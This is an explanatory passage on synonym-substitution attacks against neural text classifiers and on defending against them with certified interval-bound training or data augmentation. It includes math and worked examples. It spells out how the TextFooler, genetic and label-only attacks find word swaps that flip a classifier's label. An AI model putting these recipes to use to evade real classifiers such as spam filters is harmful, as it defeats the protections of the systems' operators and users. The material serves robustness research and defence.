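# Certified training and data augmentation against synonym attacks: when each makes a text classifier robust and when it only seems to

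## What is a synonym attack, and how is resistance to it measured?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or wanted and unwanted e-mail. Most current classifiers are neural networks that have learned the task from labelled examples. A synonym attack replaces words in a text with near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer, although a human reader would give the same answer as before.

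Two defences change how the classifier learns. Certifiably robust training minimises a computed upper bound on the loss that the worst combination of synonyms could cause. Data augmentation is simpler and adds perturbed copies of the training texts to the training data. Choosing between them requires a measure of resistance, but researchers usually can't compute the obvious one. They report substitutes instead, some of which overestimate resistance while others underestimate it.

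In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. One review opens: "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors." The network classified it as negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack changed five words. The three uses of "terrible" became "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", and later in the review "considered" became "regarded" and "kids" became "youngsters". The network then classified the review as positive with 59.8% confidence.

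The attacker in this work has black-box access, meaning they can send the classifier any text and see the predicted label and its confidence score, but not the network's parameters or training data. The attack succeeds if the classifier gets even one permitted text wrong, so the definition of "permitted" matters a lot.

### The perturbation space

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave the attacker's options a form that one can reason about. For an input $x$ with words $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the synonym set $S(x,i)$ contains the words that the attacker may put at position $i$, including $x_i$ itself. The perturbation space contains every text that takes one word from each set:

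$$B(x) = \{\tilde x_1 \dots \tilde x_L \; : \; \tilde x_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i\}$$

Recent work on certification still uses this product. In *S-GBT*, for example, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) aim to certify robustness over the same kind of space.

The choices at different positions are independent, so the number of possible texts is the product of the sizes of the sets. In the sentence "The film had terrible acting", suppose that "film" and "acting" have one substitute each, "terrible" has two, and the other words have none. Counting the original, the attacker can choose among $1 \times 2 \times 1 \times 3 \times 2 = 12$ sentences. A fifty-word review made of ten such sentences has $12^{10}$ variants, about 62 billion. In Jia and colleagues' setting, the median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ variants and the worst has $10^{271}$. Classifying every variant of the median review would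 take about $3 \times 10^{14}$ years at a billion texts per second.

What the defender would like to know about each review is its worst-case loss. Let $f(x, y; \theta)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$ with correct label $y$, that is, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The worst-case loss is

$$\max_{\tilde x \in B(x)} f(\tilde x, y; \theta)$$

For training, $f$ is usually the cross-entropy, which varies smoothly with the model's confidence. For evaluation, $f$ is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A model is robust at $x$ if its worst-case zero-one loss is 0, meaning it classifies every text in the perturbation space correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which the model is robust.

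If a classifier added up one score per word, one could easily find this maximum by picking the most damaging synonym at each position separately. In a neural network, the effect of one replacement depends on the others, so picking synonyms separately does not generally find the maximum.

Many papers also cap the number of words that may change. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, let the attacker change at most a tenth of the words. By their estimate, the average IMDB review has 242 words, of which 97 have substitutes, with 3.6 substitutes each, and $2.27 \times 10^{64}$ possible variants. That last figure is consistent with multiplying the number of options for each word without applying the cap. With at most 25 changes, the same averages give roughly $10^{37}$ variants, a tiny fraction of the original number but still far too many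 to enumerate. For SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, Ivgi and Berant estimate only 27.7 variants per sentence. A computer can try them all, which measures robust accuracy directly, and the result is called exhaustive accuracy.

### Where the synonyms come from

Programs build the synonym sets from word vectors, which are lists of a few hundred numbers that each represent a word. The usual methods place words close together when they occur in similar contexts. This is a poor test of synonymy because opposites occur in similar contexts too. In GloVe, a widely used collection of vectors, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". An attacker with that list could turn a complaint about prices into a compliment, and the attack would count as a success even though the classifier was right to change its label.

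*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) fixed this by adjusting the vectors, which takes under two minutes on a laptop. The method pushes the vectors of known antonyms apart until they are at right angles, pulls known synonyms together, and penalises any increase in distance between words that were already close. Two lexicons supplied 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. After the adjustment, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

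Distance alone is not enough, because a word like "afford" can be related in meaning and still not fit the sentence. Alzantot and colleagues therefore took the eight nearest neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 and used a language model, a network that estimates how probable a stretch of text is, to keep the four that best fitted the surrounding words. Jia and colleagues started from the same eight neighbours but kept in $S(x,i)$ every candidate that lowered the log-probability of the passage, six words on either side, by no more than 5. Some doubtful substitutions still remain, such as "toughest" for "worst".

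Jia and colleagues made another change, which matters more for measurement. They compute every synonym set from the original text and allow one replacement per position. In the original attack, each replacement starts from the already altered text, so a word can change twice, and a synonym of a synonym may be far from the original word. When they followed such chains of neighbours through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, they found 19,122 words linked in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Of the remaining words, 79% have no neighbours, so the attacker cannot change them. In the original attack, one replacement can also permit or forbid the next, so the perturbation space has no clear boundary. The space is the product defined above only under the new rules, which make it clear what a proof about the whole space covers.

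### How an attack searches the space

An attack uses a heuristic to search for an error, rather than trying $10^{31}$ texts. Its search budget is the number of model queries it may make for one input.

The best-known greedy attack is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe in detail. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this drop, and leave out function words such as "the".
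2. For the top-ranked word, collect up to 50 neighbours in the counter-fitted space. Discard those with a different part of speech, and those that shift the meaning of the whole sentence too far according to a separate sentence-comparison model.
3. If one or more of the remaining candidates flips the label, use the one that best preserves the meaning, and stop.
4. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the confidence most, and go on to the next word in the ranking.

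The attack lowered the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language network that Jin and colleagues had adapted to IMDB reviews, from 90.9% to 13.6%. On average, it changed 6.1% of the words in a review and queried the model 1,134 times. Most of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. On a set of shorter film reviews, accuracy was 11.5% with the ranking and 68.3% when Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in random order.

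Greedy search can miss a successful attack because it never backtracks. In a small example from Ivgi and Berant, the most promising text after one replacement leaves the model with a probability of 0.60 on the correct label, and the runner-up leaves it with 0.65. Greedy search takes the first, but the two texts that fool the model, with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.45, can be reached only through the runner-up. The search therefore fails, and the review counts as having withstood the attack.

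Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm reduces this risk by keeping many half-finished attempts alive at once:

1. Make 60 altered copies of the review. For each copy, pick a word at random, with a preference for words that have many neighbours, and insert the filtered neighbour that most raises the probability of the wrong label.
2. Query the model on all 60 copies. If the best copy receives the wrong label, stop.
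3. Otherwise carry the best copy over and breed 59 new ones. Each child has two parents, whose chance of selection grows with their score, and at every position it takes the word of one parent or the other at random.
4. Alter one more word in each child and return to step 2, for at most 20 rounds.

With a cap of 20% on changed words, the algorithm made the model misclassify 97% of 1,000 reviews that it had originally classified correctly. Repeating the single-word step greedily, without a population, succeeded on 52% of correctly classified reviews. The model's clean accuracy, its accuracy on unmodified test inputs, was 90%, so a 97% success rate leaves roughly 3% of all reviews correctly classified under attack. Twenty volunteers read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

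Both attacks need confidence scores, which many commercial systems do not return. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who sees only the label. Their method starts with random replacements that flip the label, then keeps swapping words at the altered positions while counting which positions appear most often in successful texts. Any of those positions can change again later, so an early choice does not rule out other combinations. They tested the method on six models, including BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o.

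### What the accuracies can prove

Attack accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack has searched for an error. It includes every input at which the model is robust, because the perturbation space of such an input contains no error for an attack confined to that space to find. It also includes inputs where errors exist but the search missed them. Attack accuracy is therefore at least as high as robust accuracy, and the gap can be larger when the search is weaker.

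Certified accuracy approaches the same quantity from below. It is the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that the model classifies every text in the perturbation space correctly. Such proofs do not list the texts. Interval bound propagation, the method that Jia and colleagues use, computes a range for the model's output that is certain to contain the outputs for all of them. If the whole range lies on the correct side, the model is robust at that input. If part of it lies on the wrong side, there may be an error in the space, or the range may simply be too wide. Inputs of the latter sort are robust and go uncounted. Since the original text belongs to its own perturbation space, clean accuracy sits at the top:

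$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{robust} \;\le\; \text{attack} \;\le\; \text{clean}$$

Certified accuracy is guaranteed not to exceed attack accuracy only if the attack and the proof use the same perturbation space and the same test inputs. Jia and colleagues used the same perturbation space for both, and ran the genetic attack and the proof on the same 1,000 IMDB reviews. If their attack could have replaced the same word twice, attack accuracy might have been lower than certified accuracy even with a correct proof.

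Imagine ten test reviews, for which someone with unlimited time has also established the truth:

| Reviews | Original text | Attack | Proof | Errors in the perturbation space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | correct | finds no error | succeeds | none |
| 5–6 | correct | finds no error | fails | none |
| 7 | correct | finds no error | fails | at least one |
| 8–9 | correct | finds an error | fails | at least one |
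| 10 | wrong | not needed | fails | the original itself |

Clean accuracy is 90%, attack accuracy 70%, robust accuracy 60% and certified accuracy 40%. In practice the last column is missing, so we know only that robust accuracy lies between 40% and 70%. Without any change to the model, a better attack would find the error in review 7 and lower the upper bound to 60%, and a tighter proof would succeed on reviews 5 and 6 and raise the lower bound to 60%.

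Accuracy under attack is thus an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. In the example, the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The upper bound depends heavily on the attack used. Ivgi and Berant tested an ordinary BERT model for IMDB with three attacks, allowing 2,000 queries per review and the same perturbation space each time. The model scored 70.2% against TextFooler, 54.1% against a genetic attack and 49.9% against a search that can backtrack. Only the lowest score is very informative, and the true figure could be lower still.

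### Always relative to a list and a limit

Robust accuracy and both of its bounds depend on the synonym list and the cap as well as the model, because these rules define the perturbation space. Jin and colleagues measured 13.6% accuracy for BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, while Ivgi and Berant measured 70.2% for BERT on IMDB under an attack also called TextFooler. The difference comes mainly from the rules. Jin and colleagues set no cap on changed words and drew on up to 50 neighbours per word. Ivgi and Berant found that some of the resulting replacements reversed the meaning, such as "unconvincing" for "compelling", so they adopted stricter filters, a cap of a tenth of the words and a fixed search budget. When they ran the attacks under the looser rules, with no limit on changes or queries, the success rate rose to nearly 100%.

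Removing a single filter can change the result. When Jin and colleagues dropped the check on sentence meaning, accuracy under attack fell from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB and from 11.5% to 6.2% on the shorter reviews. Attacks with the same name can also follow different rules. *TextAttack* (2020), which presents a software library of ready-made attacks, lists a version of Alzantot and colleagues' algorithm that forbids changing the same word twice, whereas Jia and colleagues describe the original as allowing it. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) therefore compared search algorithms with either the search space or the number of model queries held constant.

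Some results carry over when one perturbation space lies inside another. An error found in the smaller space is also an error in the larger one, and a certificate for the larger space also covers the smaller. Neither result necessarily carries over in the other direction, because the larger space contains texts that the smaller one doesn't.

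## How does certifiably robust training work?

A review has too many variants to find its worst-case loss by trying them all, so certifiably robust training computes an upper bound on that loss, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. If the bound is small, the worst-case loss is small too, so training adjusts the network to lower the bound.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the bound by tracking a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, from input to output. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives a training recipe for image classifiers, where the attacker may shift each pixel slightly. A pixel's permitted values already form an interval, but synonyms such as "film" and "movie" are separate points with no words in between, so Jia and colleagues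 first had to turn sets of words into intervals. They also derived rules for multiplication and softmax, two operations common in language models.

### A box around each word

A network reads each word $w$ as a vector $\phi(w)$ of $d$ numbers. For position $i$ in the text and coordinate $j$ of the vector, Jia and colleagues take the smallest and largest value found anywhere in the synonym set:

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j$$

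The $d$ intervals at one position form the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes that contains all the synonym vectors. Most points in the box don't correspond to any word. A proof about the whole box therefore covers more points than necessary, but it still holds for the words inside.

As the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out, this takes little compute because the program goes through each synonym set separately and never combines them. For Ivgi and Berant's average IMDB review, the program computes the boxes from roughly 450 word vectors instead of checking some $10^{64}$ texts.

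### Carrying the bounds through the network

Each layer turns the intervals it receives into intervals for its own outputs. The rule depends on the operation.

**Affine layers** compute weighted sums plus a constant, $Wz + b$. Convolutions and averages are of this kind. A sum is largest when every positive weight meets the upper bound of its input and every negative weight meets the lower bound. Gowal and colleagues express this with the centre $\mu$ and radius $r$ of each interval:

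$$\mu = \frac{\ell + u}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{u - \ell}{2}$$

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r, \qquad \ell' = \mu' - r', \qquad u' = \mu' + r'$$

Here $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The layer transforms the centre as it would an ordinary input. Contributions to the radius add up and cannot cancel, because $|W|$ has no negative entries. In this form the layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of four.

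**Monotone activations** such as ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input grows, so the new bounds are the function's values at the old bounds, $\ell' = \sigma(\ell)$ and $u' = \sigma(u)$.

**Products** of two uncertain values occur in LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and multiply their memory by "gates" to decide what to keep. A product is smallest and largest at the ends of the two intervals, so its bounds are the smallest and largest of the four products of endpoints. For $[-1, 2]$ and $[3, 4]$, these products are $-3$, $-4$, $6$ and $8$, so the result lies in $[-4, 8]$. A dot product is a sum of such products, so adding their lower bounds gives its lower bound, and adding their upper bounds gives its upper bound.

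**Softmax** turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Attention layers use it to decide how much each word counts. The weight of item $c$ is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

$$u'_c = \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{\ell_j}}$$

The lower bound on a word's weight uses that word's lowest score and the other words' highest scores. For example, if one word's score lies in $[1, 2]$ and the only other word's score lies in $[0, 1]$, the first word's weight lies between 0.50 and 0.88.

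A two-class model outputs one score, and its loss is a monotone function of that score, so bounds on the score directly give bounds on the loss. With more classes, Gowal and colleagues build a list of worst-case scores in which the correct class has its lower bound and every other class has its upper bound. If the correct class still has the highest score, the model is robust at that input. The cross-entropy of this list is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. They tighten this bound slightly by merging the last affine layer with the comparison between classes, so that terms common to two scores cancel before any bounds are computed.

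### A worked example

Consider a model with two coordinates per word, $a$ and $b$:

| Word | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| fine | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| movie | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The model averages the vectors of a two-word review and computes the score $2a - b$. A score above zero means "positive". The review is "good film", and its correct label is positive. The attacker may replace "good" with "fine" and "film" with "movie".

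1. The box for the first word is $[0.6, 1.0] \times [0.2, 0.4]$. For the second word $a$ is always 0.1, and the box is $[0.1, 0.1] \times [0.1, 0.3]$.
2. Averaging the lower bounds and the upper bounds gives $[0.35, 0.55] \times [0.15, 0.35]$, with centre $(0.45, 0.25)$ and radius $(0.1, 0.1)$.
3. The score at the centre is $2 \times 0.45 - 0.25 = 0.65$. Its radius is $2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.3$.
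4. The score therefore lies in $[0.35, 0.95]$. The whole interval is above zero, which certifies all four texts as positive.

With only four texts, we can check the answer by scoring each one. "Good film" scores 0.95, "good movie" 0.85, "fine film" 0.45 and "fine movie" 0.35. IBP's range is exact here because "fine" and "movie" happen to be at the corners of their boxes that are worst for this score.

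For a positive review with score $s$, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$. The loss is 0.327 for the original text and at most 0.533 for any variant, since every variant's score is at least 0.35.

### Where the bounds lose precision

Suppose the same model computes $a + 2b - 0.75$ instead. The four texts score between 0.10 and 0.30, so all of them are still positive. IBP returns $[-0.10, 0.50]$, which includes negative scores, so it cannot certify the prediction. The lower bound comes from placing the first word at $(0.6, 0.2)$, a corner of the box that combines the $a$ of "fine" with the $b$ of "good" but matches no actual word.

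IBP also loses precision between layers, because it does not track how values depend on each other. Suppose two hidden units both equal $a$, which lies in $[0.35, 0.55]$, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but IBP treats the units as if they could vary separately and returns $[-0.2, 0.2]$.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this second effect. For a network of two linear layers, the exact output radius is $|W_2 W_1|\,r$, while IBP computes $|W_2|\,|W_1|\,r$. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the weights, so positive and negative paths can't cancel as they can in the exact formula. The paper defines *tightness* as the exact radius divided by the IBP radius. It is 1 when IBP is exact and 0 in the subtraction example.

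Tightness is very low before training. A two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden units has a tightness of about 0.056, so its IBP interval is about eighteen times wider than necessary. Tightness falls roughly as the inverse square root of the width and exponentially with depth. Depth is one reason why *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not report a usable IBP result for BERT.

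### The training objective

If bounds this loose only measured finished networks, they would be of little use. Certifiably robust training puts them into the loss. For training examples $(x, y)$ and parameters $\theta$, Jia and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} (1 - \kappa)\, f(x, y; \theta) + \kappa\, u^{\text{final}}(x, y; \theta)$$

where $f$ is the ordinary loss, $u^{\text{final}}$ is the IBP upper bound on the worst-case loss, and $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the bound. For the IMDB models, $\kappa$ ends at 0.8. At that value, "good film" in the example contributes $0.2 \times 0.327 + 0.8 \times 0.533 = 0.492$.

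Every rule above consists of sums, products, minima, maxima and standard functions, so backpropagation, the usual training algorithm, can compute how each parameter affects the bound. In the example, "fine" and "movie" set the lower bound on the score. Training would raise this bound by changing the parameters so that those two words score higher, without having to construct the text "fine movie".

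A network with random weights gives very wide output intervals, and Gowal and colleagues found that training has to begin with small boxes. Jia and colleagues shrink each box towards the original word by a factor $\epsilon$:

$$\ell_{ij} \leftarrow \phi(x_i)_j - \epsilon\,(\phi(x_i)_j - \ell_{ij}), \qquad u_{ij} \leftarrow \phi(x_i)_j + \epsilon\,(u_{ij} - \phi(x_i)_j)$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the box is a single point, so training is ordinary, and at $\epsilon = 1$ the box has its full size. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the score of "good film" lies in $[0.65, 0.95]$ instead of $[0.35, 0.95]$. Both $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ increase linearly over 40 epochs (passes through the training data) for the bag-of-words model, which averages the word vectors as in the example, and for the CNN, which applies small filters to short stretches of text. For the LSTM, they increase over 20 epochs. Training then continues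 with both at their final values until certified accuracy on held-out reviews stops improving.

Jia and colleagues tested the schedule by holding one or both values at their final level from the start. The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, on 1,000 development reviews from IMDB:

| Model | Both rise | $\epsilon$ fixed at 1 | $\kappa$ fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 68.8 | 46.6 | 69.8 | 66.3 |
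| CNN | 72.5 | 67.6 | 74.5 | 65.3 |
| LSTM | 62.5 | 43.7 | 63.0 | 62.0 |

Fixing $\epsilon$ alone lowered the CNN's score by about 5 points and the other two models' scores by around 20. Raising $\kappa$ gradually did not help. The models did slightly better without it, although differences of a point or two on 1,000 reviews could be chance. The last column is harder to explain, because using full-sized boxes from the start barely lowered the LSTM's score when $\kappa$ was fixed as well. The larger drop from fixing $\epsilon$ alone may occur because the network trains almost normally while $\kappa$ is near zero, and the resulting weights make the bounds very loose once $\kappa$ rises, but Jia and colleagues do not test this.

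Some tasks require a period of ordinary training first. Jia and colleagues tested whether IBP can handle long chains of computation by building an artificial task in which an LSTM must tell whether the first and last words of a sequence are the same, while the attacker may replace every word in between with any other word. Training stalled unless it began with 50 epochs on the ordinary loss alone, followed by 50 epochs in which $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ rose. With this schedule, the network reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. The sequences had at most ten words, so the result is weak evidence of how IBP would perform on reviews with hundreds.

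### Why training tightens the bounds

Training can lower the upper bound by making the network's answer less sensitive to synonyms or by removing slack from the bound. Jia and colleagues gave the network a specific way to remove slack.

Their models do not use ready-made word vectors directly. They start from fixed GloVe vectors $\phi^{\text{pre}}(w)$ and pass each one through a learned layer:

$$\phi(w) = \text{ReLU}(g^{\text{word}}(\phi^{\text{pre}}(w)))$$

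The function $g^{\text{word}}$ applies the same affine map to every word, so training can stretch, shrink and rotate the whole space, but it can't move "fine" next to "good" without moving other words too. A rotation alone may help a great deal. If two synonyms are at $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the smallest box around them is the unit square, which is nearly all empty. If the learned layer outputs the difference and the sum of the coordinates, the synonyms land at $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and the box shrinks to a line with no width in the first direction. The network can then base its answer on the first coordinate, which is the same for both words.

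This works only if the program draws the box after the transformation. If it draws the unit square first and then applies the affine rule, the difference of the coordinates ranges over $[-1, 1]$, which removes the advantage. When Jia and colleagues removed the learned layer, or kept it but took the bounds before it, their CNN reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set. The full method reached 72.5% in the schedule experiment.

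For each word with neighbours, they also compared the average width of its box before and after the learned layer, in units of each coordinate's spread over the vocabulary. Without this scaling, a layer could shrink the boxes just by shrinking all vectors. After certifiably robust training, the boxes were smaller than those around the GloVe vectors for 78.2% of the words, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

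In *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) pursue the same goal more directly by training the word vectors themselves so that synonyms lie close together. Adding this to IBP training raised certified accuracy on IMDB from 76.73% to 84.78%.

Optimizing the bound can also favour undesirable solutions. An attacker can replace only words in the 50,000-word vocabulary of the counter-fitted vectors, so a network could obtain certificates by ignoring those words and classifying reviews by names and rare words, which no attack can change. Jia and colleagues prevented this by deleting every word outside the vocabulary from the input. Some of the incentive remains, because many words in the vocabulary also have no neighbours, so their boxes are single points.

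Training affects the later layers as well. Mao and colleagues prove, for linear networks and under conditions on how the weights respond to training, that a small step which reduces the extra loss caused by the box does not reduce tightness. They also measured tightness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range. It was 0.001 for a network trained against an attack and 0.803 for the same kind of network after IBP training. Images differ from text in many ways, but the propagation rules are the same, and the result supports Gowal and colleagues' conclusion from their own image experiments that a network can adapt until a crude bound is nearly exact for it.

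The adaptation restricts what the network can compute. IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. In such a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and no zero weights, only 199 of the 10,000 input-output signs can be chosen freely. On CIFAR-10, the attack-trained network classified 81.2% of unmodified images correctly, and the IBP-trained one 63.0%. Jia and colleagues saw a related problem in text. Their robust CNN classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, while an ordinary CNN classified 89% of unseen reviews correctly. Making the robust CNN wider or deeper did not help. They considered the noise from the attacks, poor optimisation and loose bounds as possible causes.

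In image classification, training with IBP has repeatedly given better results than training with tighter bounds. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the tighter bounds producing loss functions that are harder to minimise. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods. Several of these methods rely on it less heavily than pure IBP training does. SABR, for example, propagates only a small box around a point chosen by an attack. In Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, it reached a tightness of only 0.182, yet it beat pure IBP training on both clean accuracy (75.6% against 63.0%) and certified accuracy (57.7% against 51.3%). Because the small box no longer gives a true upper bound during training, a separate, more precise verifier has to produce the certificates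 afterwards.

For text, Bouri and colleagues replace the intervals with bounds on the network's derivatives. If output $i$ changes by at most $M_{ij}$ per unit of input coordinate $j$ everywhere in the input region, then moving each coordinate by $\delta_j$ changes the output by at most $\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$. They add a second sum, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$, where $T_{ijk}$ bounds the second derivatives, and penalise the size of both $M$ and $T$ in training. The first sum is already a valid limit, so adding the second can't tighten the guarantee, though penalising $T$ may make the network smoother. Their reported accuracies come from attacking the trained networks, not from evaluating this bound.

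### What it costs

In Jia and colleagues' experiments, an epoch of certifiably robust training took two to four times as long as an ordinary epoch, depending on the model. However, the method saves time in testing. For the robust CNN, computing certificates for 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5 seconds, while running the genetic attack on the same reviews took over 3 hours.

The speed at test time also makes the method easier to develop. Jia and colleagues could use certified accuracy to decide when to stop training and to compare schedules. Using an attack for these decisions would have been very slow.

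They trained against a larger perturbation space than they tested. During training, each word's box covers all of its counter-fitted neighbours. A language model filters out ill-fitting substitutes only at test time, which can only shrink the boxes. Leaving the filter out of training avoids a slow step and keeps the network from overfitting to one language model.

### When the attacker may change only a few words

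If an attacker can change at most $\delta$ words, the box is far too large, because it still contains the text in which every word has changed.

In the two-word example with $\delta = 1$, the attacker can reach "fine film" and "good movie" but not "fine movie", so the lowest score they can get is 0.45. The box gives a lower bound of 0.35, which is the score of "fine movie". The gap between the two grows with sentence length. Suppose a twenty-word sentence scores 1.0 under a linear model, and each word has one substitute that lowers the score by 0.1. With three changes, the attacker can lower the score to 0.7, but the box allows for all twenty changes and gives a lower bound of $-1.0$.

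In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) use a shape that takes the cap into account. They join the word vectors of a text end to end, so that a whole text becomes one point in a large space, and proceed as follows:

1. List the $M$ texts $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ that differ from the original $x_0$ by exactly one substitution.
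2. Push each of them away from the original by the factor $\delta$, which gives the points $x_0 + \delta\,(p^{(m)} - x_0)$.
3. Take the convex hull of these points and $x_0$, that is, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Huang and colleagues call this region a simplex.

The simplex contains every text with up to $\delta$ changes. Substitutions at different positions affect different parts of the long vector, so their effects add up. A text with $k \le \delta$ changes is therefore

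$$x_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{k}(p^{(m)} - x_0) = \left(1 - \frac{k}{\delta}\right)x_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\delta}\Big(x_0 + \delta\,(p^{(m)} - x_0)\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the substitutions it contains. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the corners, with weights that are never negative and add up to one, and any such average lies inside the hull. The number of corners is $M + 1$ for every $\delta$, while the number of texts grows exponentially.

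An affine function reaches its extremes over such a region at the corners. Huang and colleagues therefore pass each corner through the first layer and its activation, and record the smallest and largest value of every unit. From the second layer on, they use ordinary IBP. In the twenty-word sentence, each corner lowers the score by $3 \times 0.1$, and the bound of 0.7 is exact.

The simplex bound is less accurate when substitutions differ in strength, because it counts the most harmful one $\delta$ times. If one of the twenty substitutes lowers the score by 0.4 and the rest by 0.1, three changes can lower the score to 0.4 at most, but the simplex gives $1.0 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.2$. The simplex can even fail to certify a review that the box certifies. This happens for "good film" with $\delta = 2$, where the corner for "fine" scores $0.95 - 2 \times 0.5 = -0.05$. The simplex is the better choice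 when the cap is small compared with the number of replaceable words.

Huang and colleagues trained a CNN with a single convolutional layer on SST sentences with $\delta = 3$. Checking one sentence exhaustively at that cap could take up to 5,136 predictions, whereas IBP needs the equivalent of two. Their training loss has the same two parts as Jia and colleagues' but assigns the symbol the other way round:

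$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{normal}} + (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{spec}}$$

In this formula, which follows Gowal and colleagues, $\kappa$ is the weight of the ordinary loss, and $L_{\text{spec}}$ is the loss on the worst-case scores. During training, $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 0.25, so $L_{\text{spec}}$ ends with 75% of the weight, close to the 80% in Jia and colleagues' IMDB models. The values of $\kappa$ in the two papers are not directly comparable, because Jia and colleagues use $\kappa$ for the weight of the worst-case loss.

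The word vectors in this experiment stayed fixed, so the network could not bring synonyms closer together. Huang and colleagues suspected that the distance between synonyms in GloVe made the simplex too large, and repeated the experiment with counter-fitted vectors, which place synonyms closer together. IBP could then verify more sentences for every kind of training. The largest gain was 33.2%, for a network with ordinary training at $\delta = 1$. Clean accuracy fell slightly.

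## How does training on perturbed examples work, and how much can it cover?

IBP bounds the worst-case loss from above without writing out a single altered text. Data augmentation does write out altered texts, gives them the label of the original, and trains on their ordinary loss. Each of these texts belongs to the perturbation space, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum over that space. For any altered text $\tilde x \in B(x)$,

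$$f(\tilde x, y; \theta) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B(x)} f(x', y; \theta) \;\le\; u^{\text{final}}(x, y; \theta)$$

Augmentation lowers the average loss over random variants of a text, while certifiably robust training lowers the IBP bound on the worst-case loss. For example, the review "good film" has four variants. Under the score $a + 2b - 0.75$, two of them score 0.10, with a loss of 0.644, and two score 0.30, with a loss of 0.554. The average loss is therefore 0.599 and the worst-case loss is 0.644, while the IBP bound is 0.744. A low IBP bound guarantees a low loss on every variant, which a low loss on a few variants does not.

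### Three procedures

**Random augmentation** never consults the model:

1. For each training text $x$, pick one word at random from each synonym set. Do this $K$ times to get $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_K$.
2. Give each altered text the label of the original.
3. Train on all the texts together, minimising $f(x, y; \theta) + \sum_k f(\tilde x_k, y; \theta)$ summed over the training data.

Jia and colleagues used $K = 4$ in their main experiments and tried values from 1 to 64. The loss on the altered texts estimates the average loss over the perturbation space, which is below the maximum unless all variants have the same loss.

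**Offline adversarial augmentation** replaces chance with a search:

1. Train a model with parameters $\theta_0$ on the original texts.
2. Attack this model on every training text and keep the resulting text $A(x; \theta_0)$ with the original label.
3. Train a new model on both sets, minimising $f(x, y; \theta) + f(A(x; \theta_0), y; \theta)$.

The altered text may come close to the worst case for the old model, but the new model's loss on it could be anywhere at or below the maximum for texts in the space.

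**Online adversarial training** repeats the search as the model changes:

1. Take a batch of training texts.
2. Attack the current model on them.
3. Update the parameters on original and altered texts together, minimising $f(x, y; \theta) + f(A(x; \theta), y; \theta)$.
4. Go on to the next batch and attack the updated model.

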